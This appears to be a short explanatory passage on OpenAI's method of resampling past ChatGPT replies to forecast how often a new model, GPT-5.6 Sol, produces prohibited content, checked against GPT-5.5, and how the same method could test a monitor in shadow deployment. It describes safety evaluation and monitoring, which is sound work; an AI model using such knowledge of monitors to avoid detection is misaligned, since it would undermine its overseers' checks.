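OpenAI resamples responses on a large scale to forecast how often a new model will produce prohibited content. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. As a check, it did the same with GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, and the rates in the new replies typically differed from the original rates by a factor of 1.2. Overall rates can be this stable even if prohibited content appears in different conversations each time. OpenAI reports the rates for the model's output, not for its activation classifiers. The same procedure would work for a monitor in shadow deployment, because the server could sample a second reply, score it, and discard it without showing it to the user.
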